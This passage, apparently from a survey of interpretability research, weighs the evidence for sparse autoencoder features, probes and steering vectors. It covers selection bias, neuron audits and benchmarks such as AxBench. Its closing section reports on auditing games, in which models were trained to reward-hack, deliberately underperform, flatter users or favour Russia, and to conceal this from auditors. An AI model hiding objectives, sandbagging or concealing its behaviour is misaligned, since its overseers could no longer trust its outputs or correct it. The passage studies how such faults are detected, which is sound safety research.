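The calculation assumes that the features are unrelated to the labels and that whether a feature is active on each text is an independent coin toss. Correlation between features doesn't change the expected number of matches. Real sparse features are active on far fewer than half of all texts, which makes perfect matches by chance much rarer than the table suggests. But researchers seldom require a perfect match. If they accept at least nine correct labels out of ten, the expected number of matches among 16,384 coin-flip features rises from 16 to 176.

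The calculation also accounts only for chance matches. If all the cooking texts come from recipe sites, features for numbered lists and for quantities in grams will match every label, and labelling more recipes from the same sites won't rule them out. Chance matches are easier to rule out, because the researcher can pick one of the 16 features and then label ten new texts. A coin-flip feature will match all ten only once in 1,024 tries.

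### Thirty features drawn at random

Now suppose a researcher draws 30 features at random from the dictionary, tests whether each one's name fits new texts, and finds that all 30 pass. If a share $p$ of all the features would fail, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{30}$. This chance is at least 5% only if

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095.$$

The researcher can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 10% of the features on the list would fail. This holds only if the features were drawn at random from a stated list, the test was sound and fixed before anyone saw the results, and the outcomes were close to independent. The bound applies only to that list, so testing 30 features from one layer of one model gives no bound for another model.

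Thirty features chosen because they passed a test give no useful bound on the failure rate across the whole dictionary. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, the other 16,354 could all fail, a failure rate of 99.8%, and the published examples would look the same.

### Chosen cases in circuit research

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper objected to circuit research papers that rest their argument on one attractive example after another. He accepted using a few such examples to help readers grasp an idea, and admitted to printing some himself. He compared the cover images of a well-known 2017 paper on visualising neurons with random images from a deep layer of a related network, and the random ones were noticeably harder to describe. He also argued that *Zoom In* had picked a few groups of neurons out of a very large number of possible ones and presented them as coherent circuits,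 without correcting for the number of hypotheses it could have tried.

Casper extended the complaint to the choice of tasks. The circuit that identifies indirect objects in GPT-2 Small supposedly works by listing the names in a sentence, dropping any that occur twice and producing the remaining name. He tried a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone the model must name. The procedure would produce "Alice", because Bob and Charlie both occur twice, but GPT-2 Small correctly produced "Charlie". So the circuit may be right for its template, but it can't fully explain how the model identifies indirect objects. Casper added that the papers he criticised did not explain their choice of tasks, though he thought that several of them made a compelling case for the mechanism they described.

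Anthropic's researchers have since been more open than most about how they select examples. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which applies the method of Ameisen and colleagues to Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. It describes its examples as success cases and says that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. At that success rate, ten random prompts would all succeed about once in a million tries, so a reader could infer from the number of successes alone that the examples were selected.

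The figure of a quarter is useful because so few papers report a success rate, but it is rough. The researchers judged for themselves what was satisfying, and they tried prompts they expected to be interesting. A random sample of chatbot prompts, many of them longer and messier, might give a lower rate.

### What one case can prove

A single case can be enough to refute a general claim. The "rabbit" feature in Anthropic's couplet, together with the interventions on it, was good evidence against the claim that language models never plan ahead, regardless of how the researchers found the couplet. In Casper's argument, one sentence about roller skates was likewise enough to refute a general account of the task.

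This is a good defence of case studies, and it answers much of Casper's complaint. But selection can still undermine a single case. The more prompts and features researchers search, the more likely the most striking result is a fluke, as with the 16 chance matches. They need to confirm that result on examples they did not use in the search, such as new couplets with different rhymes.

An example also shows only that a mechanism exists, not how often the model uses it. Going from "this model planned a rhyme" to "this model plans its rhymes" requires a count over many couplets. The difference affects safety decisions. A single well-tested mechanism for deceiving users would be reason enough to delay a release, but a company that wants to rely on a "deception" feature as an alarm has to know how often it would fail to detect deception.

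### Selection in probing and steering

Supporters of probes present broad testing as their main advantage, so the same questions apply to them.

The concepts studied in probing papers are rarely a random sample. Labels are easy to get for parts of speech, the sentiment of a review and simple facts about geography, but nobody has a good set of labels for the case that worries Marks, in which a model reports what its evaluators believe. Success on easily labelled concepts is therefore weak evidence that probes will work on the concepts people most want to probe.

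Choosing a probe's layer or a steering vector's strength by its test score also inflates the reported result. Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which contains information about the label, and the test set has 100 texts, half of them positive. Each layer's probe would average 50% accuracy, with a standard error of 5 points. If the 32 results were independent, the best one would average about 60%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the true inflation is smaller, but the researcher may also have tried several tokens and templates, which increases it. Making these choices on one set of texts and reporting the score on another removes the inflation.

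Many of the texts also resemble one another, as the lies in *Rift* did. A thousand sentences from one template are closer to one example than to a thousand as evidence that a probe will work elsewhere. Studies also usually test few models, and most of those are small because researchers outside the large companies can't inspect the internals of the others.

Failures are the hardest results to assess. A researcher whose vector doesn't steer can try another layer, set of prompts or concept, and may never mention the first attempt, so nobody knows how many failures there have been. Tan and colleagues got uneven results across dozens of datasets, which suggests that the published successes had made steering look more reliable than it is.

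A steering study can avoid this by reporting everything it tried. The website *Neuron Persona Library* documents an experiment that pushed each of a model's 442,368 MLP neurons once up and once down, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. A gallery of only 50 such replies would have suggested that single neurons commonly hold a persona. The full count covers only one question, but readers can tell exactly what population it describes.

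Probing studies usually test hundreds or thousands of texts, while circuit studies test a handful. But most probing studies cover few concepts or models, and a study of one probe for one concept is a case study even if its test set is large. The comparisons with 113 tasks and 500 concepts are exceptions, so they deserve more weight.

### An audit of single neurons

Researchers usually train SAEs because single neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire in October 2026, disputes this for nearly all the neurons in a model. Based on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though many of these also have minor offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2 to 4% are still unexplained.

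*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a pole as one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. The two signs can mean different things, so a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two clean poles. If the poles were independent of each other, both would have one main job in only 81% of neurons.

Cammarata's note on the figure discusses thresholds at length but doesn't give a sample size or explain how the poles were chosen. He says the share depends on how many of the weaker activations are included and on what counts as one thing. In sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, though he calls these samples relatively small. An automated tool did at least some of the judging. It labeled a neuron for the Titanic as having unrelated jobs because it processed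 only the preceding text, and so missed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

He says that closer inspection of such "unrelated jobs" almost always ends this way. That may be true, but inspecting only the apparent failures can raise the share of clean poles and never lower it. A fair audit would examine a random sample of the apparent successes just as closely.

### From 2% to 90%

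Press coverage compared the 90% with a figure of about 2% from an OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023. The exact figure was 1.7%, by the project's most generous measure. The OpenAI project studied GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, and graded each description of a neuron by how well a language model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. The new audit checks whether a pole has one main job, which is probably an easier standard to meet. The blogger thezvi, who admires the essay, also warns that the two figures are not directly comparable.

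According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way. But the tools and the criterion had both changed since the earlier figure of 1.7%, so we can't tell how much of the rise reflects better explanations and how much reflects a more lenient definition.

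Neel Nanda thinks the definition is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and that several of the essay's examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning. One of these neurons responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to related things during training, and counts it as a single function. He anticipates the objection and says that the exact percentage matters little, and that why things share a neuron matters more.

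Nanda's objection is hard to dismiss. There are many possible unifying descriptions, just as there were many features in the coin-flip search, so someone who looks long enough can find a link between almost any two things. A better test of a description is whether it predicts cases that weren't used to write it. The essay's best-known example does well on this test. Researchers had long treated a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 as a mixture of cat faces and car fronts, and Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it, none of which "cats and cars" would have predicted.

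The essay also shows that a selected example helped make the opposite case. *Zoom In* introduced superposition with a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah, says it was the only such circuit they showed and the only one he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example. The circuit persuaded many people, though there is much other evidence for superposition.

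Nanda's further worry would apply even if the 90% were exact. He told Hindustan Times that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, since a harmless-looking neuron could combine with another to contribute to a harmful plan. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports harsher views from other researchers. Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and the 90% could both be right, because the 90% counts neurons with a describable function, while Hilton's figure concerns how the neurons work together.

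### The technical companion

The promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November 2026. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it does not repeat the audit of Qwen3-32B. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts. The paper reports that a majority of neurons have either a single kind of role or one that matters overwhelmingly more than the rest, which is a weaker claim than saying that 90% do. It also reports that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

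The paper's tests of its descriptions are more informative than a count of jobs. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes that test easy, as it does for sparse features. Predicting how strongly the neuron activates on each token is harder. Tigges and colleagues switched neurons off, then put back the values predicted from their descriptions. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, at least where activations were high. They also used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

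Another of the paper's results shows the risk of relying on a single model. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai measured the share of neurons that each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, which has no experts, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which is still nearly three times the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues reported. The number of neurons needed for each token grew from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so a researcher would have more to explain in the larger models. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure itself.

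Published figures depend as much on what is counted as on which model is studied. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to the output on a particular occasion, and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has a single job if judged by its output, even though the texts that activate it are about two unrelated subjects. Because the 1% figure is a share of cases judged by output, it neither confirms nor contradicts an estimate of how many neurons have a single job.

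The choice of texts to sample from also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that people originally wanted to study models' internals because models can behave in harmful ways nobody foresaw. The situations where this happens are rare in ordinary text, so a random sample of it can represent what a neuron usually does and still contain none of the cases that matter most for safety.

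### What a paper should report

Published results would be easier to judge if papers reported how many candidates were tried. Suppose a researcher reports a cooking feature that matches 18 of 20 labels. If the paper says that 16,384 features were searched, a reader can work out that about 3.3 would match at least that well if they were all coin flips. If the search found three such features, chance alone would account for them. For a probe, the number to report is how many layers, tokens and templates were tried, and for steering it also includes the strengths.

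The sampling rule should specify who or what picked the cases, and when. Researchers can still print their clearest example if they put a random sample from the same list beside it, as Heap and colleagues did with their feature descriptions. To make a claim about most concepts or most models, they have to sample concepts or models, not just more texts.

Researchers should confirm a result on held-out data that differ from the search data in whatever ways the search could have exploited. If they searched on recipes, for example, they should test on cooking scenes from novels. After searching on a single prompt, they should fix the layer, strength and threshold before testing on new prompts that call for the same behaviour.

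Papers should also list the failures, including features whose names did not hold up when tested, prompts whose graphs nobody could read, and questions on which steering had the opposite effect. Listing them weakens a result less than researchers may fear. If one of 30 randomly drawn features fails instead of none, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 10% to about 15%, which is still far stronger evidence than 30 hand-picked successes.

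## Both methods tested on the same tasks

Researchers have less room to select flattering results when they run every method on a fixed list of tasks and report all the scores. Since early 2025, several teams have compared probes, steering vectors and sparse features this way, on tasks that involve detecting a concept in a text or steering a model towards one.

### Detection on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets of texts with yes-or-no labels for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The labels show, for example, whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, or whether an athlete plays basketball. The main probes all use the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The team repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

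To build a probe from an SAE, they compared each feature's average strength on the positive and negative training examples, kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences, and fitted a logistic regression to those. As baselines, they trained five standard classifiers on the raw activations, including an ordinary linear probe, also fitted by logistic regression, and a small neural network.

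An SAE loses some information when it encodes an activation, so researchers did not expect it to help when clean data are plentiful. They hoped that using a few meaningful features would give a classifier fewer accidental patterns to fit, which should matter most when the training data are poor. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested SAEs under four difficult conditions.

| Condition | What they varied | Average result |
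|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No gain from adding SAE probes |
| Imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | 0 to 50% of training labels wrong | No gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Eight test sets with, for example, another language or altered names | Logistic regression did better |

The SAE probe had many versions, so the best test score among them would be partly luck. To avoid this problem, the team measured how much an engineer would gain by adding SAE probes to the usual methods. For each dataset, they picked the baseline with the best score on validation data, which they used only for choosing, and recorded its score on the test data. They then added the SAE probes to the candidates and picked again in the same way. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on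 the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The engineer would choose the SAE probe and get a test score 0.02 lower than the baseline's.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. In the difficult conditions, it picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but the average score still did not improve. When labels were noisy or the data had shifted, the validation examples no longer resembled the test examples, so the team compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

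Kantamneni and colleagues favoured the baselines by using layer 20 throughout, because the baselines did best there. If an SAE captures a concept in one or two features at a different layer, it would not show up in this test, whereas an ordinary probe can make up for a poor layer by combining many weak cues. Letting each method use its own best layer would have been fairer.

They also examined why an earlier study had found the opposite. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one biology dataset, using each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt instead of its strength at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once they added a baseline that could also use the whole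 prompt, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from giving the SAE probes more text.

A feature can fail when the data shifts. In one task, the probe had to recognise the phrase "living room" in French test prompts. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 on the French prompts. When the team translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French. The description was accurate for the texts it was based on, but the feature responded mainly to English, unlike the "Byzantine Empire" feature, which is active in three languages.

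The SAEs did best where the labels were bad. CoLA is a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it differed from CoLA's labels looked ungrammatical. Three language models labeled 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority label differed from CoLA's on 25% of them. On those sentences, the single feature matched the majority label more often than a 128-feature probe, which did better than logistic regression. This is plausible because the SAE was trained without the labels, so it could not reproduce their errors. But all three methods had about the same accuracy across the whole set, so the feature must have done worse on the sentences whose labels were right.

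### Detecting harmful requests

A Google DeepMind study from March 2025 covers a single task in more depth. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained a classifier on 4,046 prompts to detect when a user of Gemma 2 9B was asking for help with something harmful, then tested it on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some test prompts disguised harmful requests in ways that the training prompts had not, and others contained alarming words but were innocent requests.

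The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. The best single sparse feature did worse, although it came close in some cases after the team trained the SAE further on chat transcripts. A classifier using five or more features was nearly perfect on prompts like those in the training set but transferred less well to the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

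A score of 0.999 is somewhat suspicious, because several deception probes with similarly high scores turned out to detect something other than deception. But this test set included prompts that separated harmful intent from alarming vocabulary, its most obvious proxy.

The linear probe also benefited from the SAE. The team found the question-mark feature described earlier while inspecting the SAE features that best separated the two sources of training prompts. The sources also differed in other formatting, such as brackets at the end of a prompt. The team removed these differences before training the probes it compared. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned them too and scored lower on new prompts. The comparison therefore measures how well each classifier does on clean data, but not how much the SAE helped to clean the data.

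How much this favors sparse features depends on whether a simpler method would have found the same flaw. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a collection of human and AI-written texts. One feature reached an AUROC of 0.82 by responding to punctuation, because the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. The team then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it also scored punctuation highest. Smith and colleagues think this method would probably have exposed their question marks. It is less likely to work when the flaw is only the second or third strongest influence on the probe, because a probe combines everything it responds to into one score.

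### Would a perfect SAE have won?

In an exchange about the DeepMind study, Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not have won, because the study tested whether a classifier generalizes better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts. He considered this a separate question from how well SAEs describe activations.

An invented example supports him. Suppose harmful requests come in 20 equally common kinds, and a perfect SAE has one feature for each. The training prompts include only five kinds. A classifier that uses those five features gives the other 15 kinds the same score as harmless prompts, so its AUROC across all 20 kinds is

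$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.625.$$

If the 20 directions share a component, an ordinary linear probe can learn that component from the five kinds and detect the rest. The probe would easily outperform the SAE, even though the SAE had described the activations without error.

Marks would consider a different test fair, one in which people read the feature descriptions and decide which features the classifier may use, as they did in SHIFT. DeepMind selected its classifiers' features automatically, so human understanding played no part in the choice.

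Nanda replied that the study was only one reason for his loss of confidence in SAEs. Attempts at other tasks, including removing knowledge from a model, had also failed, and SAEs had well-known faults such as feature absorption. He argued that if SAEs were a large advance, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them. He also thought that failing to detect harmful intent counts against SAEs whatever the cause, because people care about that task. He would have been satisfied if SAEs had lost by only a little, but he took the size of the gap as a sign that they had not found the right concepts.

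Marks is right that the gap could mean either that the SAE missed a concept or that the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the probe combines many smaller ones. Smith and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but they also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, with no limit on the number of features. Marks's objection does not apply to this test, because a perfect SAE would not lower the probe's score, whatever the concept. The score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones, or 0.039 with the SAE trained further on chat. The loss is therefore a fault of the SAEs, which discarded information that mattered mostly on new prompts.

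The fault may be repairable. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. The SAEs failed when familiar concepts appeared in new combinations. The team then replaced the encoder with a slower procedure that searches for the best sparse description of each activation separately. This did not fix the failure when the procedure used the SAE's dictionary of learned directions, but it was almost perfect with the true dictionary. So the SAEs failed because of the directions they had learned, and a sparse description could have worked with the right ones.

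Barin-Pacela and colleagues also argue that linear probes can fail when concepts outnumber dimensions. An unfamiliar combination of other concepts can then push an activation across a probe's threshold, as happened when the cooking probe accepted (3, 4). They estimate that if a model has a million concepts and 100 are present at once, reading them all linearly takes about 20,000 dimensions, while a nonlinear method needs about 920. These figures are rough at best because they leave out unknown constant factors. They also apply to recovering every concept, while someone who trains a probe usually wants only one.

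On real activations, the slower procedure with a learned dictionary beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets for Gemma-2-2B. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that it also beat ordinary probing, but only on the much smaller Pythia-70M. This is some reason to hope for better dictionaries, but it does not overturn the results on larger models. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in probing with the newer ones.

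### How AxBench scores steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of steering methods. It tested two layers in each of two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts per layer from a public list of SAE feature labels. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses containing it, and the model to be steered wrote 72 without it. The supervised methods learned from these 144 examples. The SAE method instead used the feature whose label had supplied the concept.

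To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions, such as a request to write a poem, and steered it towards the concept as it answered. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept ($c$), whether it was relevant to the instruction ($r$) and whether it was fluent ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

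Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a harmonic mean of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Any rating of 0 makes the whole score 0, so a model that answers every request by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" scores 0 however strongly it expresses the concept, whereas an ordinary average would give it some credit.

For each concept, the team tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and tested the best one on five others. The table shows averages over the four layers. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, AxBench's own method, learns one direction for both detecting and steering.

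| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not possible |

Prompting, which here means telling the model to include the concept, steered better than every method that adds a direction to the activations. Its lead was widest on the larger model, where it scored about 1.07. Steering with a difference in means had a higher average score than steering with SAE features, but its win rate on individual concepts was only 58.7%, counting a tie as half a win.

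The two SAE rows differ in how Wu and colleagues chose the feature for each concept. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept in their examples, instead of relying on the published labels, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the linear probe's 0.940. So most of the SAEs' poor detection result came from bad labels, and a suitable feature usually existed. Wu and colleagues also partly blame the labels, because the automatic method that produced them tends to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. But choosing features by their detection performance did not improve the steering score, which stayed at about 0.16. Either the SAEs lacked good features for steering, or finding them requires a different method.

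### Choosing features by their effect

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do contain features suited to steering. The paper classifies each feature using the 20 tokens it most strongly promotes, according to the model's output weights. An *input feature* is active on those tokens when they occur in the text, while an *output feature* makes the model more likely to write them. Few features do both. In Gemma-2, input features are more common in the early layers and output features in the late ones.

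To find output features, they strengthen a feature while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look at which of the 20 tokens then ranks highest among the model's predictions. If this token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, they calculate

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p.$$

The output score is $P$ with the feature strengthened minus $P$ without strengthening. One feature that was active on the word "primary" scored almost zero, and strengthening it either had no effect or made the model repeat "school". Another feature promoted "hair" and scored 0.81. Strengthening it by a suitable amount led the model to describe a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

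Arad and colleagues then ran AxBench's steering test on Gemma-2-9B, with and without features whose output score was below 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
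| LoRA, as AxBench reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Part of the two- to threefold improvement they report came before they removed any features. At layer 31, repeating the test was enough to raise the score from 0.140 to 0.387, three quarters of the total gain. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the rise. They also used a different judge from AxBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other methods' scores were taken directly from AxBench rather than from a repeated test, so the comparison with LoRA and ReFT-r1 is uneven. Within their own test, removing features with low output scores improved the average by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31.

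The filter also makes the comparison uneven, because it drops concepts that steer badly instead of finding better features for them. The filtered SAE average therefore covers only the concepts that had an effective feature, while the averages for LoRA and prompting cover every concept. Arad and colleagues have good evidence that their score identifies features that steer well, which is useful to anyone working with SAEs. To show that SAEs compete with supervised methods, they would have to score those methods on the surviving concepts too.

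There is also no dependable way yet to combine features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that adding more top-ranked features did not steadily improve steering under any existing ranking it tested. Beyond some point, features with little effect or the wrong effect outweighed the helpful ones.

### Choosing features with better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen tried to fix the labels by matching features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags on Stack Exchange posts. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. They also applied a lenient version of Arad's filter, then tested each feature on 20 instructions, using some to choose its strength and the rest to score it.

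On several forums, the features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA. Prompting still did better, and its score also rose with the new labels, possibly because a label like "baseball" is easier for a model to follow than a typical SAE label. When Jørgensen and Hansen counted only whether the concept appeared, the gap between features and prompting nearly closed, so most of the difference must come from relevance and fluency. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model, which prompting does not cause.

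Jørgensen and Hansen's explanation for AxBench's low scores is partly mistaken. They write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for each method and concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more instructions to choose the strength, which should reduce noise. But when they tested 100 random features with the features' original labels, their results largely agreed with AxBench's. The improvement is therefore more likely to come from better labels and the selection of features.

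Without the output filter, features chosen by how closely their activity matched a tag still steered nearly as well. This seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing features by their activity did not help. A likely reason is that AxBench had to find a feature for each of 500 given concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could search all the pairs of features and tags and keep the 50 best. A feature that matches a common tag very closely may well have the effect its label suggests, even if the best available feature for an arbitrary concept does not.

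Whether a method comes "close to LoRA" also depends on how well LoRA was tuned. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a LoRA score of 0.914 on AxBench's 500 concepts for Gemma-2-2B, after trying four learning rates. AxBench reported about 0.64 for the same model. Nobody has shown that LoRA would improve as much on Gemma-2-9B, the model used in both rebuttals, but the size of the improvement on Gemma-2-2B makes "close to LoRA" a weak standard.

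### What the supervised labels change

AxBench models the situation of an engineer who already has a concept in mind and wants the model to talk about it. The two rebuttals start from the SAE and look for features that steer well. If an SAE has a good feature for only 50 of 500 requested concepts, it is of little use to the engineer, even though the average steering score for those 50 could be excellent.

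Relying on labels also removes much of the SAE's practical advantage, which is that it can work without them. Someone with thousands of tagged posts could compute a difference in means or train ReFT-r1 for each tag, without an SAE. A fair comparison would give these methods the same posts and tags, including tags that no feature matches. Jørgensen and Hansen compared their features with prompting on the same labels, but took the scores for the other methods from AxBench.

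Choosing a separate strength for each feature is easier to defend, because strength is measured in arbitrary units and a value that barely changes the text with one feature can garble it with another. Choosing it this way makes the comparison fairer, as long as researchers choose the strengths on one set of instructions, score them on another, and do the same for every method.

Jørgensen and Hansen's result is, however, stronger evidence about the model than its ranking suggests. An algorithm found the directions without using the tags, and the tags then predicted the effect of strengthening a feature. Jørgensen and Hansen had tuned the matching procedure partly by checking how well the concept came through in steered text, which made success more likely. But they tuned it on one layer and seven of the eleven forums, and they report mostly similar effects across all eleven. The prediction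 could easily have failed on the other four. A LoRA adapter that scores just as well provides no comparable evidence, because it was trained to produce the concept by whatever means worked.

### Performance and internal structure

The same mismatch between how well a method performs and how much evidence it provides appears throughout these comparisons. In AxBench, a classifier that only counts words, with no access to the model's activations, detected concepts with an AUROC of 0.914. This was far above the score for labelled SAE features and not much below the linear probe's 0.940. The concepts were mostly easy to recognise from vocabulary, so the probe could detect them using little more from the model than a record of which words were in the text. Its score is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the concepts in any deeper sense.

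Prompting steered the model better than the other methods tested, but it likewise identified nothing inside the model. This hardly matters to an engineer, and the results support using the simplest method that works. But someone who wants to know how the model represents a concept can't learn that from a prompt's success.

A label such as "mentions of living rooms" can be tested, and the French prompts showed that this one is wrong as stated. AxBench's low detection scores, across 500 concepts per layer, are good evidence that the published labels often fail to describe their features, and anyone who uses such labels to interpret circuits should take that into account. The features may still correspond to something in the model that nobody has described correctly.

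In AxBench, the linear probe was among the best methods at detection and among the worst at steering, below even the SAE features. Wu and colleagues confirmed, on a large and varied set of concepts, that the direction that best reads a concept is usually a poor one for producing it. Zou and colleagues had found the same for the pleasantness of scenarios. AxBench reports averages, so a few concepts may be exceptions, and steering varies widely between prompts. Still, a probe's accuracy alone is not a good reason to expect its direction to control the model.

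None of these comparisons can show which method finds the directions a model uses, because nobody knows what those directions are in Gemma or Llama. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest running such comparisons on models trained to play board games, where researchers know more about what the model has to represent. Researchers could then score a method on whether it finds the right features, as well as on whether its classifier performs better.

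## Finding a problem nobody had labelled

The main claim for sparse features is that they reveal things nobody thought to look for. A benchmark with a fixed list of concepts can't test this. A test requires a model with a fault that somebody knows about but the investigators don't. In an auditing game, one group trains a fault like this into a model and another group tries to find it.

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, which is called reward hacking, and then to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) adds that some of the teams used SAEs to identify the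 behaviour and trace it to the training data.

The teams could not have trained a probe for the objective, because they had no label for it. The game is fair evidence that SAEs can help people find a problem they had not anticipated, but weaker evidence that the teams needed SAEs to find it. Marks later said that semantic search, which finds documents by their meaning, had been a good baseline in the same game. He takes this mainly as evidence that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised. In the same discussion, another researcher thought it unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's internals.

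Simple methods don't always work. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a separate game, access to models' outputs alone was not enough to identify the models that deliberately underperformed.

### Auditing 56 models

Four teams and one model are too few to rank tools, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent and the single model with 56. All 56 are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Four models share each behaviour. Two learned it from conversations in which an assistant behaved that way, and two from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all 56 not to confess, using a more effective method for one model in each pair.

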